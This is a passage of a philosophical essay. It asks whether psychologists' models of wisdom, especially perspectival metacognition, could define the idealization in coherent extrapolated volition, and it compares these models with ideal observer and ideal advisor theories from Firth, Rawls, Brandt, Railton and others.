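# Perspectival metacognition as a condition on idealized reflection

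## Extrapolated volition and the psychology of wisdom

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after some specified improvement of their knowledge, thinking or character. The term comes from research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. A machine powerful enough to reshape the world needs a goal, and people's present wishes are often mistaken, confused or in conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed that the machine should instead act on the wishes humankind would hold under better conditions of thought, so far as those wishes agree.

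Psychologists have spent about forty years trying to define and measure wisdom, without machines in mind. Many now consider it centrally a matter of what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls perspectival metacognition. This means monitoring and steering one's own thinking by tracking the limits of one's knowledge and coordinating several viewpoints. The observable strategies, which they call wise reasoning, include intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives, recognizing uncertainty and change, and looking for ways to balance or reconcile interests.

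Anyone who appeals to a person's improved wishes has to say what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky described his own phrases for it as poetic. Psychologists who study wisdom have definitions and scoring sheets, which raises the question of whether their work could supply the missing definition of improvement.

### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that it is in B. Handing over box A would honour Fred's request but would be a poor way of helping him. Yudkowsky offered several accounts of why. Fred will be sorry when he opens an empty box, and he will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the diamond all along, and asked for box A only because he guessed that the diamond was in it. Had he known one simple fact, the diamond's location, he would have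 asked for B. Yudkowsky called Fred's actual choice his "decision", and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

Most people would make that correction without noticing that they had imagined a better-informed Fred. The imagining is easier to notice when the question is bigger. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks him what he would put in the code of a very powerful one. He would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and he would probably write different programs depending on how he changed along the way. But some of his present wishes already bear on the matter. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is. So extrapolation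 may give a firm answer to only some questions about a person.

Yudkowsky thought that a designer who tried to avoid this trouble by programming good values directly would get them wrong. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten principles leaves out the rest, and a machine that followed the list might keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. Designers' values also reflect their time. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, including changes that most people now regard as moral progress, and there is little reason to suppose that moral change has finished. Tarleton (2010), in a second paper titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defended the approach on similar grounds, arguing that if a system discovers which goals people would endorse on reflection, its makers don't have to choose one normative theory and program it in.

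There is also a political argument for extrapolated volition. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal for an online reference site, Yudkowsky compared people who disagree about values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither physicist would accept a machine with the other's number built in, and neither would be happy with a compromise number, but both could accept a machine that works out the answer from evidence. People who disagree about values might likewise agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the physicists share a subject matter that settles their dispute, and Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that every human being is implicitly asking the same moral question.

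He was also wary of people applying the idea to each other. In 2004 he wrote that friends should not extrapolate each other's wishes beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. The authority of an extrapolated wish therefore depends heavily on the quality of the procedure used to extrapolate it.

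### The clauses of the formula

Yudkowsky originally defined coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as the wish humankind would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...". Each of these conditions removes a different kind of fault.

"Knew more" corrects factual errors. When Fred learns where the diamond is, his request changes but his aims don't. "Thought faster" addresses poor problem-solving. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer an elegant method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, meaning any straightforward expansion of a mind's existing processes with more neurons or computing power.

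The third clause concerns character. Fred now decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An observer who could inspect Fred's mind would find that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to be free of hatred, a hope that would deepen as he matured. His talk of protecting others is a rationalization, because he actually plans to kill Steve out of hatred. If that hatred were reduced, Fred would reject the plan and look back on it with horror. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. It is wrong by Fred's own standard, and the extrapolation only gives that standard more weight than he manages to give it today.

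Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" to avoid extrapolating Fred into the hermit he would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. People change by living and arguing with others, and Yudkowsky hoped that modeling this interaction would capture the social forces that make people kinder. The procedure could leave out social influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash television.

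The first two clauses give a person better information and more capacity to think, while the other two change the person. None of the four describes how the improved person reasons, such as how they handle an argument they cannot settle or an opponent who has thought just as long and remains unpersuaded.

The rest of the formula governs the results. The machine should leave options open where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made. Where wishes conflict, it should consider their strength and consistency as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and consistent preference in 10 per cent of humanity might counter a slight, confused one in 60 per cent. The procedure should leave out desires that people would not want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

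### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky introduced three terms, which he warned were ad hoc, for ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast gives a person a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if they got it and complain indignantly if they did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious; Fred's repudiation of the murder is an example. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

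Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated wishes that have little spread or muddle on the point in question, without strong disagreement from others. This definition leaves open whether people's extrapolated wishes will agree. In a clarification reproduced on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that the machine should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. He expected more knowledge and better thinking to increase agreement, since many disputes rest on different guesses about facts or on bad solutions to problems. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing in common, and in that case he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely without forcing an answer.

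His first set of rules also favoured vetoes. If people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, in a way nobody alive can understand, that is a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake but a weak reason to fill present lives with it. Before finishing the paper, he decided that such rules might make the system too hard to improve, and he kept them only as possible features of a later arrangement.

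Humanity would choose that later arrangement. The programmers write only the initial dynamic, the first extrapolation procedure, which is meant to find out what procedure (or constitution, or other institution) people would want in its place. It need not be perfect, but it must be definite enough to run. Yudkowsky granted that different acceptable starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, so a condition on reflection that the programmers add or omit at the start could still matter after the procedure has rewritten itself.

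The Arbital restatement (LessWrong's copy, last edited in August 2023, credits Yudkowsky and other editors) reduces the formula to three conditions: people would know everything the AI knew; think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments; and know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together. Yudkowsky now recommends CEV only for a later, well-understood system, never for a first attempt, and concedes that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, raises another difficulty. Some things that could change a person's mind are good arguments, while others, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that disrupts the brain, merely change it. An extrapolation has to count the first and exclude the second by criteria that people would endorse,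 but the page does not supply those criteria.

### The scientific study of wisdom

Paul Baltes, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, launched the modern study of wisdom in the 1980s. According to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, he asked people of all ages to think aloud about invented dilemmas, such as a close friend who has decided to end their life or a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to marry immediately. His team scored the answers from 0 to 7 on five criteria, now known as the Berlin model: knowledge of human nature, knowledge of strategies for handling life's difficulties, understanding that people hold different values, awareness that priorities shift with context, and tolerance of uncertainty. High scorers saw more than one possible response and asked questions that would help the fictional person think ahead. In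 a 1990 study, Baltes found wise answers equally often among young, middle-aged and older adults, which counts against the expectation that extra years of growing up would be enough to make people wiser.

Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998) emphasizes the purpose of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the theory as saying that a wise person uses knowledge and skill to achieve the common good. They balance their own interests against those of others and of society, and the short term against the long term, and they adapt to their surroundings, change them or find better ones. Sternberg also required positive ethical values. A designer who used his definition would therefore build part of the moral answer into the procedure, whereas most of the Berlin criteria describe how a person handles a problem.

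The MORE model, by Judith Glück and Susan Bluck, describes how people become wise. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) places it among the developmental theories, in which wisdom comes from reflecting on experience and life-changing events are the main catalyst. According to the model, whether people learn from such events depends on the psychological resources they bring to them. *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* lists five: openness, reflectivity, emotion regulation, empathy and a sense of mastery, which combines full awareness that life is uncontrollable with trust in one's own ability to cope. Of the older theories, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky's fourth clause.

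*Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* treats the various models of wisdom as compatible, and in 2020 a group of researchers combined their common elements in the Common Wisdom Model. This compatibility doesn't settle whether good ends are part of wisdom or only tend to accompany it, which matters a great deal for an extrapolation procedure.

All these researchers separate wisdom from intelligence, which matters here because "thought faster" is roughly a request for more intelligence. Baltes argued that analytical skill alone does not make a person wise. The psychiatrist Dilip Jeste told Knowable Magazine that some of the smartest people are the worst people they can be. His remark is anecdotal, and the kinds of problem that call for wisdom give a better reason for the distinction. Johnson and colleagues list several that defeat ordinary analysis: values that share no common scale, choices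 that will change the chooser's own preferences, outcomes that nobody can enumerate, and calculations too large to carry out. More computing power would plainly help with the calculations, and more knowledge might make the outcomes easier to enumerate, but neither would do much to help a parent weigh fairness between two children against peace in the family.

### Replacing or supplementing

Wise reasoning could enter an extrapolation procedure in two ways. It could replace the conditions "knew more, thought faster", so that a person's conclusions would count as authoritative if they had reasoned wisely, however much they knew. Or it could supplement those conditions, so that the person would have to know more, think faster and also reason wisely.

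Replacement is appealing because psychologists can score how a person reasoned about a dilemma, while nobody can inspect a person who knows everything an AI knows. The diamond example shows its drawback. A humble Fred would doubt his guess and might ask around, but if nobody present had looked in the boxes, he still wouldn't know to ask for box B. Supplementing keeps the fact that Fred needs, but it might add nothing, since a person who already knew everything relevant would have little ignorance left to be humble about. It is useful only if some disagreements or mistakes would remain however much people knew and however fast they thought.

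Yudkowsky seems to have thought that his clauses already covered wisdom. When a reader spoke of what people would want once they were "wise enough, smart enough", he replied that he was trying to specify exactly that. He also opposed letting programmers write in their own criteria of wisdom.

No published extrapolation design found so far adopts wise reasoning in either form, though one may exist. *Positive Alignment* (2026) paraphrases CEV as what humanity would want if people were, among other things, more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable and reflective, but it doesn't explain what "wise" adds, and it prefers more immediate goals to any extrapolated endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations and not with human flaws, comes nearer to making an idealization condition explicit. It observes that "knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and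 competence, and proposes holding AI systems to those directly, along with honesty and lawfulness, because people can check accuracy and competence today. These requirements apply to the AI's conduct and don't include perspective-taking or humility.

The most similar proposal comes from Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists that includes Igor Grossmann, who helped develop the Common Wisdom Model. They share Yudkowsky's fear of freezing today's values, and they suggest aligning AI systems with the right reasoning strategies instead of the "right" values. But they want the AI itself to reason wisely while it deals with Fred as he is, rather than work out what Fred would want if he reasoned wisely. They leave people's values to go on developing through argument and institutions.

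## What the consensus models call perspectival metacognition

An extrapolation procedure that required wise reasoning would need an account of it, and until recently psychologists had not agreed on one. When Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, entered the field, he found that researchers used several terms for the same thing and the same term for different things. In Metacast's podcast interview *The Science of Wisdom with Igor Grossmann* (2020), he recalled planning a conference in Colombo for philosophers and psychologists, including scholars from Asia. He cancelled it after the 2019 Easter bombings and instead gathered about fifteen wisdom researchers in Toronto that July, with two participants joining remotely from China. They followed the precedent of a 1990s task force that set out what intelligence researchers agreed on after the dispute over the book *The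 Bell Curve*.

### The Toronto model

The group also surveyed many more scholars through the mailing lists of psychological societies and of networks that link psychology with philosophy. Replies came from the Americas, Europe, Russia and East Asia. Some questions offered fixed choices, while others asked respondents to write out how they define and measure wisdom, so that the survey could capture ideas its designers had not thought of. Grossmann had expected little overlap among people with such different methods and was surprised by how much he found. The two features that recurred most often were moral aspirations and a family of habits for managing one's own thinking.

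The resulting Common Wisdom Model appeared in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). In a passage that Metacast reproduces, the article defines wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing". This excellence consists in perspectival metacognition, defined as "features of meta-comprehension and meta-reasoning that apply to problem-solving" whose outcome affects other people. Meta-comprehension is a person's sense of how well they understand something, and meta-reasoning is their monitoring and control of their own reasoning.

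Grossmann gives the example of a man whose partner confesses to an affair. His first impulse is to leave the house. If he used perspectival metacognition, he would ask what he knows about how it happened, how someone else would look at it, and whether it followed a quarrel or came unexpectedly. These questions guide his thinking but don't settle whether he should leave.

The definition alone would cover almost any careful thought about other people, so the model's four parts have to make it more specific. *Wisdom in the digital age* summarizes them as balancing different viewpoints, knowing the limits of one's knowledge (epistemic humility), considering multiple perspectives, and adapting to context. Progress Focused's *A common model of wisdom* (2020), a blog summary, lists narrower habits under each part. Balancing includes integrating points of view and respecting opposites. Humility includes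 open-minded thinking and seeing through illusions. Considering perspectives includes foresight and long-term thinking. Adapting to context includes practical reasoning and adjusting behaviour to achieve a result. Some of these groupings are loose. Long-term thinking, for instance, is a way of considering perspectives only if a person's future self counts as another point of view.

Two other surveys suggest that the agreement is real. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) compares the model with a 2010 study in which 30 experts rated 47 characteristics from 1 to 9 for their importance to wisdom. Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge had the highest average rating, 8.8, and most of the other highly rated items fit one of the model's two components. In *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey*, Grossmann (2021) asked 107 scholars which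 characteristics were central to their own view of wisdom. They most often chose open-mindedness and consideration of diverse perspectives, pursuit of truth, and epistemic humility. Only 43 of 152 respondents knew the Common Wisdom Model, and those who did were most likely to agree with its emphasis on metacognition.

The model's lead author ran the 2021 survey in English only, and respondents chose from a list that he and others had drawn up earlier. Even without these limitations, a survey of experts could show that a field shares a concept, but an idealization condition (a requirement that a reflecting person must meet before their conclusions count as authoritative) would need evidence that people who reason in this way reach better conclusions, which a survey of experts can't provide.

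### Three later accounts

Glück and Nic Weststrate proposed a wider model in 2022, of which perspectival metacognition is only a part. They had noticed that different measures of wisdom rarely correlate above .30, although the definitions behind them have a lot in common. They explain in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that each school had studied one part of a larger whole. The integrative model has three cognitive components (knowledge, metacognitive capacities and self-reflection) and three noncognitive ones (an exploratory orientation, concern for others and emotion regulation). The noncognitive components moderate the cognitive ones, so they determine how far a person's ability to think wisely affects what the person does. Someone who reasons well about a problem in a laboratory may therefore act foolishly under stress. A calm and kind person may also act foolishly if they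 lack knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues, in the 2026 journal version of their paper on wise machines, went the other way and divided perspectival metacognition more finely. They begin with object-level strategies, which produce candidate solutions to a problem. These include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures such as calculation. Such strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost", so a person needs other strategies to manage them. The paper lists six:

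- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others.
- Epistemic deference is willingness to defer to other people's expertise.
- Perspective seeking draws on multiple perspectives.
- Viewpoint balancing recognizes and integrates discrepant interests.

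These strategies contribute to three regulating functions: seeking the inputs that an object-level strategy needs, resolving conflicts between strategies, and monitoring outcomes to catch absurd or disastrous ones. According to Johnson and colleagues, ordinary metacognition, such as checking a proof or one's memory, serves tasks that have a clear standard of accuracy. They say perspectival metacognition is for problems that require coordinating several partly incompatible standpoints, and that its goal is the clearest possible view of the situation rather than a single correct answer. That makes it an awkward fit for an extrapolation procedure, which has to end with something a person wants, because two people could both see a situation with perfect clarity and want different things.

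The third account is Grossmann and Weststrate's, in *Navigating the Unknown*, an article for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. They treat folk ideas about wisdom, such as proverbs and admired figures, as a stock of possible strategies, and perspectival metacognition as what regulates the choice among them. The preprint defines it as "the capacity to recognize epistemic limits, coordinate viewpoints, and track uncertainty and change".

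The table compares the names these accounts use. The column "Wise reasoning as scored" lists the features psychologists score when they measure wise reasoning, and the column for the integrative model draws on its description of how wise people behave.

| Component | Common Wisdom Model | Wise reasoning as scored | *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* | Johnson and colleagues | Grossmann and Weststrate |
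|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of one's knowledge | Epistemic humility | Intellectual humility | Reflecting on one's own biases | Intellectual humility | Recognizing epistemic limits |
| Several perspectives | Considering multiple perspectives | Seeing others' perspectives | Listening to the people involved | Perspective seeking | Coordinating viewpoints |
| Context | Context adaptability | Considering the broader context | Seeing the larger context | Context adaptability | Context-sensitive choice of strategies |
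| Uncertainty and change | Foresight, as part of considering perspectives | Recognizing uncertainty and change | Weighing short- and long-term consequences | Scenario flexibility | Tracking uncertainty and change |
| Bringing views together | Balancing viewpoints | Integrating perspectives; searching for compromise | Balancing the interests involved | Viewpoint balancing | Coordinating viewpoints |
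| Others' expertise | – | – | Consulting others for advice | Epistemic deference | – |
| Emotion | – | – | Emotion regulation | – | – |

The accounts all include humility and attention to other perspectives, under nearly the same names, so a designer could adopt both without choosing between schools. The accounts differ most over how to integrate the perspectives once a person has considered them.

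### The cardiologist

Johnson and colleagues illustrate their scheme with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist whose patient has symptoms she doesn't understand. Her object-level strategies include her clinical judgement and algorithms that score a patient's risk. She shows intellectual humility when she recognizes that her usual strategies don't fit the case. She then seeks another perspective by consulting a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. She shows context adaptability when she asks whether something unusual about this patient limits the relevance of her colleague's expertise, and epistemic deference when she adopts his view.

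The paper's account of Daphne doesn't include the other two strategies, but both could apply to her case. With scenario flexibility, she would consider how the illness might develop if her colleague were right and how it might develop if he were wrong. Viewpoint balancing would matter if the patient dreaded an operation that his family wanted him to have. Daphne uses the regulating functions throughout the episode. She seeks an input when she asks about the history, and she resolves a conflict between "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She would monitor the outcome by checking that the new diagnosis led to a plausible treatment.

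Daphne's question has a correct answer, which later tests may reveal, so her case applies the strategies to a problem that ordinary metacognition could largely handle. The patient's disagreement with his family is closer to what the definition describes, because no test would settle how much his dread should count. The original example omits the strategy for dealing with such disagreements.

### Balance and compromise

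Daphne considers both her own diagnosis and her colleague's, then adopts his rather than a compromise between the two. This is consistent with the Common Wisdom Model, since a person can balance two viewpoints and conclude that one of them is right.

Psychologists who score wise reasoning, however, have often given credit for seeking compromise. A training study in *The Psychology of Wisdom* scored people's reflections before and after a month-long intervention on several features, including "search for compromise". The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), a 21-item questionnaire about how a person reasoned in one recalled conflict, also covers the search for a compromise. Yet when Brienza, Kung and colleagues introduce the scale in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, they describe wisdom as unbiased reasoning that guides a person toward a balance of interests. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*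 calls the corresponding component "integrating different perspectives" and lists seeking compromise among the traits that people outside the field associate with wisdom.

Integration, balance and compromise are different. A teacher who hears from a bully and his victim integrates their perspectives by working out how the quarrel looked to each boy. She balances their interests by giving each the weight it deserves. She compromises if she gives each boy part of what he asked for, though she may have good reason to give the bully none of it. The word "viewpoint" makes the three easier to confuse, because Johnson and colleagues define viewpoint balancing in terms of interests, and a viewpoint can be mistaken in a way that an interest cannot. In the Common Wisdom Model, balancing one's own and others' interests is one of the moral aspirations.

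In another example, Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she advises them to compromise for now and put their relationship first. Johnson and colleagues suggest that she may have used a rule of thumb such as "prioritize family relationships", which is an object-level strategy. She uses metacognition when she checks the advice, and she would question it if one child were taking advantage of the other. So compromise is one candidate solution, and perspectival metacognition helps Willa decide whether it suits the case. A measure that awards points for seeking compromise therefore credits a type of solution as well as the reasoning that is supposed to choose it.

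A search for compromise starts from the presumption that each party should get something, even if the person searching concludes that no compromise is acceptable. An extrapolation procedure that required this search would therefore favour some conclusions from the start, whereas one that required only balance would let people reach any conclusion once they had weighed the viewpoints. The Common Wisdom Model supports only the requirement of balance, although part of the evidence about wise reasoning comes from scores that reward compromise.

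### Neighbouring concepts

Wisdom researchers have long distinguished wisdom from intelligence, and the two levels of strategy clarify the distinction. Solving a tricky integral takes intelligence, while perspectival metacognition helps a person see whether calculation is the right approach. Wisdom and intelligence are harder to separate in practice. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that people's scores for wise reasoning about written dilemmas correlate with crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge.

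Calibrated confidence is a narrower skill. A person is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the statements they call 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. A perfectly calibrated Daphne could give her first diagnosis a 60 per cent chance of being right and still act on it without asking anybody. Johnson and colleagues observe that researchers have good methods for measuring this kind of self-knowledge, which work even with animals and can separate skill at a task from skill at judging one's own performance. But these methods require a known right answer, and there is none for a parent who has to weigh fairness between two children against peace in the family.

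The boundary with actively open-minded thinking is harder to draw. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses that term for searching out evidence against a favoured conclusion and treating it fairly. The Common Wisdom Model already places open-minded thinking under epistemic humility, and considering other perspectives is one way to find contrary evidence. Perspectival metacognition mainly adds adapting to context and balancing viewpoints. If an extrapolation procedure already required people to be actively open-minded, most of what perspectival metacognition added would come from the component that researchers define least consistently.

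### Emotion and theory of mind

The journal that published the Common Wisdom Model printed nine critical commentaries with it. In one of them, Glück used herself as an example. After more than twenty years of research, she can produce an answer to a difficult life problem that would probably score as wise, yet in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to. She concluded that the model describes wise reasoning very well, especially in the laboratory, but leaves out the emotional abilities that wise behaviour requires. She also thought that emotion affects the reasoning itself. For example, a mother who wants to learn from a fight with her teenage daughter has to ask how she contributed to it, which is more painful than blaming puberty.

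Glück attributed the omission to the method, because a model built from what most researchers agree on will leave out whatever only some schools study, even if it is essential. She pointed out that the 2010 experts had rated empathy at 8.3 and emotional regulation at 8.0.

Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, replied to the commentaries. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, report that the reply treated emotion regulation as already part of perspectival metacognition, and empathy as more or less the same as perspective-taking. Few of the researchers in the original survey had considered emotional intelligence necessary for wisdom, and none had considered it sufficient. Kristjánsson and colleagues found the reply inadequate, because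 taking someone's perspective shows how that person sees a situation, which may not be an appropriate way to see it. The reply also creates a measurement problem, because if emotion regulation is part of perspectival metacognition, a score based on humility and perspectives alone leaves some of the concept unmeasured.

The reply on empathy also bears on an objection about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The Common Wisdom Model excludes this ability on the ground that perspectival metacognition concerns a person's own thinking. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, argued that this exclusion is inconsistent with the model's own examples. In one of them, a traveller must catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding, but can catch it only by stealing a ticket from a distracted and apparently wealthy stranger.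 According to the model, an unwise person would simply apply the rule against stealing, while a wiser one would also consider loyalty to the friend.

Lees and Young asked how the traveller comes to think of loyalty. If he imagines that his friend will feel betrayed, or remembers how others reacted to an earlier lapse, he is using theory of mind. He could avoid using it only if he had learned about loyalty as a rule, perhaps from a book, but then he would be reasoning much like the person who applies the rule against stealing. They also doubted that weighing loyalty against theft is metacognition, since a diner can weigh taste against health without thinking about his own thinking.

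Their first argument is hard to answer if perspectival metacognition concerns only the self, but the model's defenders have not kept to that restriction. A University of Waterloo announcement describes the strategies as ways to shift perspective on one's own and others' thoughts. If empathy is roughly perspective-taking, as the defenders told their critics, then the model already includes some understanding of other minds. Johnson and colleagues offer a tidier account, in which theory of mind is an object-level ability to form a picture of what someone else believes or wants, and metacognition is the ability to judge when such a picture is needed and how far to trust it.

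Under either arrangement, a person who considers other perspectives may get them wrong. Lees and Young knew of no study that had tested whether people who score as wise judge others' thoughts and feelings more accurately. Someone who misjudges them could satisfy every component in the table while carefully weighing views that nobody holds.

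## Ideal observers and what a condition on reflection must achieve

An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge with stipulated qualities whose reactions fix or reveal what is right. Philosophers who describe such judges have mostly stipulated that the judge makes no factual mistakes, which removes the danger of misreading other people. Other philosophers have adapted the idea to the question of what is good for a particular person, and have replaced the judge with an improved version of that person. Yudkowsky's account of Fred's volition belongs with these accounts, so most objections to them apply to it as well.

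### Firth, Rawls and Brandt

Roderick Firth drew up the best-known list of an ideal observer's qualities in 1952. According to his theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, so no mistake about what happened or what will follow can affect his reaction. (Firth left out ethical facts because an observer who consulted them would make the definition circular.) He is also omnipercipient, meaning he can imagine all those facts vividly and at the same time. Without this quality, he might know that a famine killed a million people and feel very little. He is disinterested, with no special stake in his own family or country, and dispassionate, with no jealousy or grudge towards anyone in particular. Both qualities prevent partiality. He is consistent, so he always reacts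 to the same act in the same way. In other respects he is normal, because a being without ordinary human psychology might not react at all.

Firth conceded that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes the remark and objects that such an observer is too remote, because it is unclear how we could find out his reactions or why those reactions should bind us. It is also hard to see how a mind that holds every fact at once could be otherwise normal.

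Ben-Moshe prefers the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith's impartial spectator. In Smith's account, people learn to see themselves through the eyes of those around them, then notice that real bystanders are often misinformed or have something to gain. Since they want to deserve praise, not just receive it, they imagine a bystander who is informed and impartial. At first this spectator applies the standards of one society, so in a slaveholding society he might count only slaveholders among "everyone concerned". He can judge the society itself once he stops restricting who counts. On this account, the conditions come from what people already do when they correct one another, and real people can come closer to meeting them.

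John Rawls had also asked for much less than omniscience. The competent moral judge of his 1951 article "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" needs only average intelligence, the general knowledge expected of such a person, and the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls meant having the habits of following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying ready to reconsider, and allowing for one's own prejudices. These habits guard against bias, and the judge also imagines being in the position of each person in the conflict to avoid overlooking anyone's interests. Rawls treated the considered judgments of such people as evidence from which to work out moral principles. He refused to define competence by race or class, because nobody had shown that such traits help a person know anything. The psychologists' list of wise reasoning habits has far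 more in common with Rawls's judge than with Firth's ideal observer.

Richard Brandt turned from judgments of right and wrong to a person's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which involves repeatedly and vividly bringing to mind all the relevant information available in the person's own day. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog when he was four may still fear dogs even though he knows that most are harmless. Brandt's procedure would have him recall this fact often enough, and at the right moments, for it to affect his fear. The procedure is meant to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or accidents of upbringing. Any desire that persists counts as rational, even if it seems odd.

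### The ideal advisor

Theories of this kind developed in response to counterexamples. Against the view that whatever a person desires is good for her, Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Perhaps, then, her good is what she would desire if she had the facts. As Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, philosophers then added that she must know about the alternatives, be able to understand what she knows, have experienced the lives open to her, and choose suitable means to her ends. But meeting all these conditions would make her a different person. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, the labourer can learn little about how to spend his evening from that self's wish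 for a hard mathematical problem.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed defining a person's good by what his informed self would advise. On this view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. If a labourer's informed self is a mathematician, he can enjoy theorems himself and still recommend something else to the labourer.

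David Lewis (1989) proposed that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. The acquaintance ensures that people respond to what the thing would really be like. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), asked what a fully rational version of a person would want the actual person to do. Full rationality requires all relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that have been worked into a coherent, justified whole. Smith expected fully rational people to converge in their desires.

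Smith illustrated the difference between advice and example with a squash player who has just lost and is angry enough to hit his opponent with the racket. His rational self, who isn't angry, would walk over and shake hands. But that self would advise the angry man to leave the court.

Loeb (1995) suggests that full-information theories appeal to people because we identify with our motives more than with our stock of knowledge, so it seems possible to perfect our knowledge without changing who we are. The phrase "knew more" appeals for the same reason. Loeb nevertheless thought full-information theories untenable.

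### Whether one mind could know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995) argued that nobody could be the fully informed advisor. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. To say which life is best for a person, the advisor must know what each possible life would be like to live.
2. Knowing this requires the sensibilities of someone who lives that life.
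3. Some of these sensibilities exclude one another.
4. The advisor must compare the lives from a single standpoint.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that they would have no independent personality from which to prefer either. An advisor might instead live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the self who recovered them would still have to view the obtuse life from some standpoint, and the memory would horrify a sympathetic self.

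Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that the advisor is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and that her argument doesn't apply to more modest theories. If "full information" means everything that this particular person is capable of knowing, she doesn't need to experience lives that she is incapable of experiencing. This is a good reply, but it gives up the comprehensive view that made full information attractive. A merely possible advisor is also less useful to a designer than to a philosopher, because the designer has to predict what the advisor would choose. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations removed by full information play a fundamental role in shaping how people value things at all.

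Rosati's second objection grants that the advisor could exist. A person's good must connect with something she cares about. To understand her options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and so may come to care about things the person does not. Norlin's example is a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor would have to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, but if the woman has no empathy, she may not be moved by the advisor's wish that she stop.

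According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allowed that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek advice. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, the advisor can appeal to that ideal, as Yudkowsky appealed to Fred's hope of being free of hatred. A woman without any such ideal remains a difficulty for both Beaulieu and Yudkowsky.

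### What the advisor should want

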